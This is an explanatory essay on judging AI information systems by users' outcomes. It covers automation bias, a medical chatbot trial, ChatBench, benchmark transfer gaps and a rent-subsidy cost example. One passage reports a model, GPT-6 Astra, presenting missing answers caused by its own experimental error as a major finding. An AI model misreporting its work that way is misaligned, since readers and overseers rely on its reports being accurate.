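# Making and judging AI systems that people can rely on for information

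## What trustworthiness means for a system that gives people information

Many people now ask chatbots the questions they once asked a doctor, a lawyer or a search engine. Vision systems, which describe or classify images, read labels aloud to blind people and mark suspicious spots on medical scans. In both cases, people act on information from a machine and suffer the consequences if it is wrong. Researchers who study trustworthy information systems try to work out when such reliance makes sense, how to tell, and how to build systems that deserve it. They draw on machine learning, decades of research on pilots and plant operators, and philosophy.

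Suppose a woman comes home from a long flight with a sore, swollen calf and asks a chatbot whether to worry. The cause may be a strained muscle, which needs rest, or a blood clot, which needs treatment the same day. The chatbot replies that a strain is most likely and that she should rest. The reply, her belief in it and what she does next are separate, and each can go wrong without the others. For example, she may believe the reply but go to a clinic anyway because her sister insists on driving her, or doubt it but stay home because the clinic has closed.

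Developers mostly measure the reply alone. They score the model, which is the trained program, on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, with no user present. This measures only the model, but the woman's health depends on the whole system, which also includes the interface, the users, the staff around it and their procedures. In her case, the system includes the chat window, any warning printed beneath the reply, and the nurse's telephone line to which the company might have directed her.

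Trusting a system is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the information a system gives. An observer can record reliance, but usually has to ask people about their trust. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action unless something intervenes, such as lack of time or the effort of using the machine.

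A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves reliance for a given purpose, regardless of how its users feel about it. The same chatbot may deserve reliance when it explains what a blood clot is but deserve very little when it judges whether a particular patient has one.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration helps the woman, but she still has to decide what to do. A well-calibrated "80% likely to be a strain" leaves a one in five chance of something else, which is a large risk if the alternative is a clot. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Below, "calibration" always refers to the model's confidence, and "trust that matches capability" refers to their idea.

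### Four ways an answer can turn out

There are four possible results, depending on whether the answer is correct and how the user responds to it. The table shows the case where the woman has a clot.

| | She follows the answer | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** ("see a doctor today") | Appropriate reliance: she gets treatment | Underreliance: she stays home with a clot |
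| **The answer is wrong** ("rest the leg") | Overreliance: she stays home with a clot | Appropriate reliance: she goes anyway and gets treatment |

Both kinds of failure have the same result for her, which is one reason to count underreliance as a harm rather than as healthy scepticism. The two are not always equally harmful. If she had only strained the muscle, she would have lost an evening in a waiting room by following a wrong answer.

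The table also shows why a high rate of agreement between users and a system proves little. If a model is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts everything will land in the top left cell nine times in ten without judging any of the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They hold that appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They found that researchers still use several competing measures of appropriate reliance.

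A person can also make the right decision about an answer for a bad reason. She may accept a correct answer because she checked the evidence, or because the prose was fluent and the layout looked medical. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that the behavioural table misses this difference. It says that to give a user adequate grounds for relying on a particular output, a system must make the limits of its competence plain at the moment of use, let the user inspect and contest the basis of a claim, and treat what she knows about her own situation as evidence. On this view, an accurate system can still fall short if, for instance, it overstates its certainty about answers that happen to be correct. The framework offers principles but no scoring method, and the table remains easier to measure. But the framework explains why a builder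 should care how users reach their decisions, since a habit of accepting fluent answers fails when the model is wrong.

### Misuse, disuse and trust that matches capability

The two failures in the table were named long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching a machine on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting a machine that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

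They observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 people who ask about a sore calf have a clot. A system that warns 9 of those 10, and wrongly warns one in ten of the other 990, issues 108 warnings, of which 99 are false. A designer anxious to catch the tenth clot will lower the warning threshold, which adds more false warnings. Users who learn that eleven in twelve warnings are false will start to disregard all of them, including the nine correct ones.

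Lee and See asked what part trust plays in the misuse and disuse of automation. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. On a plot of trust against capability, the right amount of trust lies along the diagonal. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

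Trust needs to be more than right on average. Lee and See add that it should have resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a comparable difference in trust. It should also have specificity, meaning that a person trusts the parts of a system separately and adjusts that trust as circumstances change. Specificity is probably the hardest demand to meet with a chatbot, because people use the same text box to have a prescription explained, doses added up and a rash interpreted, and nothing about the box shows that the model may be much better at one of these tasks than at another.

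The studies Lee and See collected suggest that trust only loosely follows capability. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowered operators' trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. Visitors found websites more credible when the sites listed a street address and showed photographs of the organisation. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They allow that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it. A rise in users' reported trust is therefore an improvement only if they trusted the system too little before.

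### Automation bias

People weigh a machine's suggestion differently from other evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the name automation bias to the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it, or against other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term to AI in general, using it for the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

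The effect can be large. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a false prompt for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed 3.92 of the six false prompts, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

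Students still did better with the aid overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five, or sooner if its failures fell on the most important events. Someone deciding whether to approve or remove the aid could reach opposite conclusions by looking only at the total or only at the failures.

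In a questionnaire, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directions, but their average estimates were about 81% and 82%. At the controls, they still followed most of its mistakes. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Anyone judging a chatbot should therefore watch what users do and treat their stated opinions as a separate measurement.

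In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried adding another crew member, adding the word "verify" to each prompt, and instructing people that they must verify. None of these reduced errors of omission or commission. Teaching people about automation bias cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) was more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. The two findings are compatible, since the training in Skitka's experiment reduced errors of commission but did not eliminate them.

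Why it happens is less clear. Skitka found more errors among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, while the 2010 review explains it mainly by attention, particularly when several tasks compete for it. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can mislead people about the causes and lead them to choose the wrong remedy, usually more training. The objection is fair. In the table above, overreliance means only that somebody followed a wrong answer, whether they were lazy, busy, or had no means of knowing better.

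These experiments are old, and a student flying with a joystick is in a different situation from a woman asking a chatbot about her sore leg. She has more time than a pilot. But she has no always-accurate gauge to check the chatbot against, and the students overlooked the one they had.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting AI at all. People are annoyed if a shelf they rely on to hold their books collapses, but they feel betrayed if a friend who promised to look after the books sells them. Betrayal makes sense only if the other party could have had good will, or could have recognised an obligation and kept it. These philosophers argue that a chatbot can do neither, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it, and that talking about trust is dangerous because it draws attention away from those who built and sold the chatbot.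 Ferrario (2025) writes that philosophers have long been converging on the idea that trust is reliance "plus an extra factor", which goes back to Annette Baier in 1986, and finds it somewhat disheartening that the debate over AI continues.

Their opponents deny that the extra factor must be a motive. People speak of trusting instruments and institutions without confusion, and a standard for machines need not copy the standard for friends. According to a summary by Karnatak and colleagues, the philosophers Simion and Kelp base an AI system's trustworthiness on its function. The system's purpose gives it obligations, and it is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to fulfil them. A symptom checker that reliably sends people with clots to a doctor would qualify, even though it has no good will. Lee and See take a position between the two camps. They write that automation has no intentions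 but embodies those of its designers, and people readily attribute motives to a machine that talks.

The two camps disagree about whether something without a mind can be trusted, and no user trial will settle that. Little of the practical work depends on the answer, because both accept that a machine can deserve reliance or fail to. Below, "trustworthy" means deserving reliance, and "trust" means only the attitude that users report. The sceptics' warning about responsibility still holds. If the woman's clot goes untreated, the parties who owe her an explanation are the company that released the chatbot and whoever chose to offer it for medical questions.

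### When the answer is about an image

Vision systems raise the same questions, but it matters a great deal whether the user can see what the system is describing. Suppose a blind man photographs a box of tablets and the system reads out "500 milligrams". If the box is marked 50, he cannot tell from the reply, and he cannot look at the box. He can take a second photograph, feel the shape of the packet, remember what the pharmacist told him or ring a sighted friend. Without a check of this kind, he cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so appropriate reliance in the strict sense is impossible. Avoiding a mistake then depends mostly on the system, which has to be right or make clear that the picture is too poor to read.

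A radiologist who uses software to mark possible tumours has the scan in front of her and the training to overrule the software. Its errors may still mislead her, since research on automation bias shows that experts are not immune. If the software marks nothing, she may search less carefully and miss a tumour, which is an error of omission. If it marks a harmless shadow, she may call a healthy patient back, which is an error of commission. Software for her use should therefore be judged by whether she reads scans better with it than without it.

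The woman with the sore calf falls between these two. She cannot see inside the vein, but she knows when the pain began and whether the swelling is getting worse, and she can describe these symptoms to a nurse. All three people could use the same model, with the same benchmark score, and be right to rely on it to different degrees.

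## Why benchmark scores do not predict what users achieve

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers complete questions. The woman with the sore calf doesn't start with a complete question. She must decide what to mention, make sense of the reply and choose what to do. Two experiments, one with medical scenarios and one with school and university questions, measured how much of a model's benefit is lost in those steps. In both, people using a strong model usually did worse than the same model on its own. The experiments had conflicting results on whether people did better with a chatbot than without one.

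### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the medical experiment. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill, work out what might be wrong and decide where to go for help.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

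The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 answers.

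The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without a participant in between, and searched the conversations for relevant conditions the models had mentioned. This let them track whether the right answer was present at each step.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
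| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. A relevant condition came up about 26 percentage points less often in the models' conversations with participants, and the rate was at least 34 points lower still in the participants' answers.

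Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because an answer counted as right if any one condition in it was on the doctors' list. That rule favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The trial does not show why. Perhaps people can check their symptoms more easily against a health service web page, which sets out the symptoms of each condition, than in a conversation.

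The models' near-perfect score was for naming the condition, which is easier and matters less to a patient than choosing where to go for help. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, while random guessing would have scored 20%. Participants with chatbots did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was statistically indistinguishable from the control group. A person who suspects a clot can still decide to wait until Monday, and participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

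People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. Their opinions of the chatbot were a poor indicator of how much it had helped them, as was the case with Skitka's students and their automated aid.

### Where the answers got lost

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues argue that a chatbot for patients will need the same skill.

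The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused on a single phrase in the message that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In two others, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. One reply recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a participant in Britain.

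In the most alarming example, two participants given the scenario of a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent replies to similar messages. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The different advice may therefore be due as much to that missing detail as to inconsistency in the model. Even so, the symptoms the first participant reported were reason enough for a warning.

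Even when a model suggested a correct condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, so they would have done nearly as well by picking at random from the model's suggestions. Some of this was underreliance, in the terms of the table in the previous section, because participants left out a correct answer that the model had given them.

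A layperson can't tell from a list of two or three conditions which to take seriously, and some participants relied on the model's manner instead. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A shrewder participant apparently held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions, and another steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it had misinterpreted the pain of a kidney stone.

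### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Some of the gap could come from the change of task, since answering medical exam questions differs from dealing with an imagined illness. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided this problem in *ChatBench* by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. They used MMLU, a widely reported set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. After removing questions with errors, they chose 396 from five subjects: elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios.

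In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered three questions on their own and nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The question and its options stayed on the screen. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting because people with real questions usually have to put them into words themselves. Half the participants tried each question themselves before using the chatbot, and the other half used it from the start.

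For comparison, the researchers asked each model every question 50 times with no user involved. The table shows the share of correct answers for GPT-4o. The middle column comes from people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | User alone | User with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% |
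| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% |

In mathematics and physics, people did much better with GPT-4o than without it, but still scored well below GPT-4o alone. In moral scenarios, the scores for people alone, GPT-4o alone, and people using GPT-4o were too close to tell apart. With Llama, the weaker model, people scored about the same as the model alone in mathematics and physics. In moral scenarios, they scored 72% and Llama alone scored 49%. Evidently, users don't always get the full benefit of a model's strengths, but they can make up for some of its weaknesses.

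GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average when the models answered alone, but the gap shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who had tried the question first. A buyer who compared only the models' solo scores would greatly overestimate what the stronger one adds. Chang and colleagues suggest that a small model running on the user's own device might be the better choice for some purposes.

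A model's performance on a question also only roughly predicted whether its users would get that question right. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. If users had done exactly as well as the model on each question, the correlation would have been 0.88 or higher, falling short of 1 only because of random variation.

The conversations help to explain this. Only 34% of them resembled the benchmark, with the user typing something close to the original question and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user with GPT-4o got a question wrong, although GPT-4o on its own had got it right in all 50 attempts. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and the user submitted a different one. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most of these users had opened with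 something other than the original question, often a related one that left out a fact the problem depended on. The failures came mainly from what users told the model, as with the participant who never mentioned where the gallstone pain was.

Rewording the question sometimes helped. Some users reached the correct answer on questions that a model almost never got right alone, and in nearly half of those cases the model had given that answer in the conversation.

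The chatbot helped people in this experiment but not in the medical one. When participants tried a question before using the chatbot, it led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change only 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. Two differences in design probably explain much of the contrast. Chang and colleagues gave participants a complete, well-formed question with the right answer among four options. They also forbade outside tools when participants worked alone, whereas the medical control group could use the internet. ChatBench therefore compares using a chatbot with having no help, while the medical trial compares it with using a search engine. Someone deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public needs the medical trial's comparison, since the public already has search engines.

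### Exam questions and simulated users as substitutes

Trials with people take effort, so both teams also tested whether something cheaper could have predicted their results.

Bean and colleagues first tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly cleared the usual pass mark of 60%. In all 30 pairings of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. The exam scores were also largely unrelated to how participants fared, so a buyer could not rely on them to pick the better model. In several pairings, the model scored above 80% but fewer than 20% of participants named a relevant condition. Some pairings rest on very few exam questions (only six dealt with tinnitus), which would obscure any relationship but is very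 unlikely to explain repeated gaps of 60 points.

They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, described its symptoms to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They were also unnaturally alike, and in 26 of the 30 pairings either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted real participants' choices of action and did not predict their success at naming conditions.

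Chang and colleagues had more success because they trained their simulator on real conversations. Without that training, GPT-4o playing a user made too few mistakes, and the correlation between its results and those of real users was only about 0.4. After training on conversations about 237 of the questions, the correlation on the remaining 159 rose to 0.63 for chats with GPT-4o and 0.65 for chats with Llama.

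The gain looks smaller when compared with the simplest alternative, asking the model the question with no user. On the same test questions, this gave correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The untrained simulated user was therefore a worse predictor than no user, and for Llama the trained one was only slightly better. Training also required thousands of real conversations on the same subjects with the same two models. Simulated users may well help developers find faults early, when they want to try many versions of an interface. But on this evidence, developers cannot use them to predict how real people will do, especially on a new subject, where nobody has yet collected the conversations needed for training.

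### Newer models

Both experiments used models from 2024, which today's models far outperform, so their figures don't estimate what people achieve with a current chatbot. A newer model might ask for the missing symptom or put the most dangerous possibility first, and either would narrow the gap between model and user. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would only grow.

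Tests of 2026 systems show that scores can drop even when no live users are involved. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat window and the API, the direct connection between software and a model that most benchmarking uses. Across nine benchmarks, answers in the chat window were 3.4 percentage points less accurate on average, and they varied more when the researchers repeated a question.

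Some drops are much larger than the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in the chat window on a test of sycophancy, meaning siding with whoever is telling the story. Neither adding the hidden instructions that chat products are believed to use nor changing the available settings closed the accuracy gap. Companies do not disclose which version of a model each route uses, so some of the difference may come from different models. The cause hardly matters to a person using the chat window, because the published score was measured on something other than what she is using.

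The systems' ranking also changed between the API and the chat window. On MMLU, the benchmark ChatBench is based on, all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). On a harder test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the rankings nearly matched (0.96). Small differences between high scores are therefore the least informative, yet buyers comparing leading models often have to rely on them.

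A high benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's work. The two models at the top of the index were among the six, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

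In an earlier round, in October, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), work by the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on the graders' checklist. Hong, Burnham and Bye count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted that report would have been worse off than one who had no report, even though much of it was sound.

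An index can also hide differences between models, because it averages over their strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An average over work tasks can hide such differences too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few of them could also move the average a long way. A law firm should give more weight to the tasks that resemble its own work, and preferably set some itself.

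The models Epoch tested worked alone, and people only graded their work. The results are therefore about the gap between benchmark questions and real tasks. How much users gain from a model's work still has to be measured.

### From harder tests to useful ones

In the April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the history of AI so far as a cycle in which researchers invent a method, show that it raises a benchmark score, and then build a harder benchmark. Yao argued that this cycle had stopped making sense because one general recipe was solving new benchmarks faster and faster. The recipe trains a model on vast amounts of text and then teaches it to reason by trial and error. AI had passed bar exams and won gold medals in mathematics, but judging by economic output, Yao wrote, "the world hasn't changed much". Yao called this the utility problem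 and considered it the most important problem in AI.

Yao traced the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness to assumptions in the tests that researchers had stopped noticing. A typical benchmark gives a model its whole task at the start and leaves it to finish alone, but a real customer explains a problem bit by bit and reacts to the replies. Benchmarks also treat every task as separate, so they don't measure whether a model gets better at a job with experience, as an employee does. These assumptions did little harm when models were weak, because almost any improvement in ability made a model more useful. Yao argued that once models are strong, researchers should design tests around usefulness in the real world and use the general recipe for building models to solve them.

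The economic part of the argument is the weakest. Output can lag for many reasons unrelated to tests, such as the time firms need to reorganise their work. But eighteen months later, with newer models, Hong and colleagues still saw AI's economic impact growing more slowly than its scores. They blamed benchmarks that compare new models with old ones instead of with people, that favour tasks which are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to pass. The medical trial directly supports Yao's point about working alone, since the models did much worse once people had to describe the problem themselves. It also counts against one of the remedies Yao mentions, which is to put a simulated user into the test.

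A group at Stanford proposes to score the person and the model together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* calls this a centaur evaluation, after the creature that is half human and half horse. The designer of such a test must specify who the human is and what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The lab writes the score as

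Y = f(K, L)

where K is the amount of computing the model may use, L is the number of minutes the person spends, and Y is how well the two perform. Setting K to zero gives the person alone, and setting L to zero gives the model alone. The difference between the joint result and each of these is the uplift, which is what one partner gains from the other. The formula also lets a tester ask how much an additional minute of the person's time would improve the result, which matters to anyone who has to pay for that time.

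ChatBench found that in high school mathematics, people alone scored 41%, GPT-4o alone scored 85%, and the two together scored 70%. Working with the model raised people's scores by 29 points but left them 15 points below the model's own score. These results suggest that a pupil who only wants the answer would do better to paste in the question and copy the reply.

That conclusion does not carry over to the woman with the sore calf, because the score for the model alone assumes that somebody has already written the question. ChatBench took its questions from MMLU, and three doctors wrote the ones in the medical trial. Nobody has written up her case, and she is the only source of the facts. She therefore has no "model alone" result to compare with, and the system has to be judged by how well it works with her. The model's score on a complete write-up is still useful as a rough measure of how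 much a better conversation could gain.

The Stanford lab also makes the broader claim that testing models against people encourages developers to build replacements for workers instead of tools for them. This prediction about incentives is plausible, but measuring people and models together is justified even if the prediction is wrong. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations. It says tests of people and models together are scarce because studying people is expensive, the results are hard to repeat exactly, and many machine learning teams have little experience running experiments with human subjects.

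### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, and much of the evidence against them also shows where they work. For ChatBench, models working alone produced 118,717 answers, while the part with human users yielded 7,336 conversations and needed several rounds of recruitment. A developer can run a benchmark with the same questions on every new version of a model and notice at once if an update has made it worse at arithmetic. No user trial can offer this, because people differ from one another and remember what they have seen. Two companies can also compare their results on a benchmark without finding similar groups of users.

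A model's ability also limits what it can contribute. Users may succeed despite a weak model, as those with Llama did in moral scenarios, but the credit is mostly theirs. A chatbot that cannot recognise a clot from a full description is unlikely to recognise one from a partial description. A low score is therefore a much better reason to reject a model than a high score is to release one. Large differences in scores are also informative. People with GPT-4o did better than people with Llama, though by much less than the scores suggested, and Wang and colleagues found that rankings held up well on the test where systems were far apart.

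Letting models answer in their own words is also an easy way to bring benchmarks closer to what users experience. Many published scores come from tests that require the model to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues found that these scores differed from real users' results by an average of 21 percentage points, and were sometimes far too low. When they let the model answer in its own words, as it would in a chat, the average difference fell to 10 points.

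Testing with people takes money and time, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the answers in under eight weeks. The work of seven doctors, the pilot studies and the researchers' time cost more. The trial was published sixteen months later, when developers had already moved on to newer models. A company testing its own chatbot with users does not have to wait for a journal. It can screen each new version with benchmarks and run the user trial only on the version it means to release.

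## Choosing the result for users by which to judge the system

In the medical trial, people with chatbots were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and about as good at deciding where to go for help. Whether the chatbots did harm or merely added nothing depends on which of these results is used to judge them. The people who build or buy a system should choose that result before they test it, because once they have the scores, everyone involved has a reason to prefer the measure on which the system did well.

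To choose the result, the people judging the system need to know who the user is, what decision she faces, what she would do without the system, what a good result would be, and how bad each kind of error would be. Answering these questions takes no technical knowledge, and someone who has worked with the users for years will often answer them better than an engineer.

### A chatbot for a rent subsidy

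In a hypothetical example, a city pays $300 a month towards the rent of households whose income is below a limit that rises with household size. To apply, tenants fill in a long form, attach payslips and a lease, and wait for an officer to decide. An award lasts a year. The city's housing office wants a chatbot that tells tenants whether they qualify.

The office pays for the chatbot, but the user is a tenant whose wages change from week to week and who may be reading on a phone. A charity worker looking up the rules for clients would already know the jargon and want the exact rule, so a chatbot that suits her could confuse the tenant.

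Tenants will ask the chatbot "Do I qualify?", but the officer decides that, and the tenant has to choose whether to apply, not apply or ring an adviser first. Even if the chatbot cannot determine whether she qualifies, there may be good grounds for it to advise her that applying is worth her time.

Without the chatbot, some tenants read the office's web page, some ask a neighbour, and many do nothing. The office can estimate how many do each from last year's applications and by talking to tenants who never applied. A good result is that eligible tenants apply and ineligible tenants don't waste time applying, where eligibility means what an officer would rule on each tenant's full papers.

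The chatbot's two possible errors have very different costs. If it discourages an eligible tenant from applying, she loses $3,600 over the year. If it encourages a tenant who doesn't qualify, that tenant loses an afternoon and an officer spends an hour on the form, which together might be worth $120.

Suppose 1,000 tenants ask, and 400 of them qualify. The table compares two versions of the chatbot with having no chatbot and with a leaflet that tells everyone to apply. It assumes that tenants follow whatever advice they get.

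| | Eligible tenants who do not apply | Ineligible tenants who apply | Right decisions | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 160 | 100 | 74% | $588,000 |
| Version A | 60 | 20 | 92% | $218,400 |
| Version B | 10 | 140 | 85% | $52,800 |
| Leaflet | 0 | 600 | 40% | $72,000 |

Version A leads to right decisions most often, but its errors cost four times as much as version B's. Even the leaflet, which gives 600 people bad advice, does better than version A. A developer who aimed only for accuracy would have picked version A, the worst of the three.

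These costs are guesses, so the office should check how far off they would have to be to change the ranking. Version A would beat version B only if a needless application cost more than $1,500, which is hard to believe. The choice between version B and the leaflet is much closer, because the leaflet is better if a needless application costs less than about $78. The office should therefore find out how long its officers spend on needless applications before it pays for a chatbot.

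The sums also omit some harms. A tenant who misses the subsidy may lose her home, and 600 hopeless applications could delay everyone's payments. Tenants who learn that the chatbot always tells people to apply may ignore it, as people ignore an alarm that is usually false. Totals can also hide which tenants the errors harm. If the 10 tenants whom version B discourages from applying all have irregular wages, the chatbot is failing one group badly, and the office will notice only if it reports that group's results separately.

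### What each measure captures and misses

An outcome measure is the result for the user by which the office judges the system. Here it is whether the tenant makes the right decision about applying, with each error weighted by how serious it is. This is awkward to collect because officers rule only on tenants who apply. Someone would have to gather the papers of those who did not and work out their cases too. Developers are therefore tempted to use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome.

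| Measure | What it captures for the tenant | What it costs to collect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | Whether she was right to apply or stay away | An officer's time on full papers, including those of people who never applied | It ignores how much effort the decision took |
| Task finished | Whether she sent the form | Almost nothing, from office records | A hopeless application counts as a success, and a correct decision to stay away as a failure |
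| Time saved | Minutes spent, compared with the web page or helpline | A comparison group | A quick wrong answer scores well |
| Understanding kept | Whether she still knows months later which changes in income to report | A follow-up test without the chatbot | She may know the rules and still never apply |
| Satisfaction | Whether she liked the conversation | Almost nothing, from a rating button | Correct bad news scores badly |
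| Return visits | Whether she came back | Almost nothing, from usage records | She may return because the first answer failed, or stay away because it worked |
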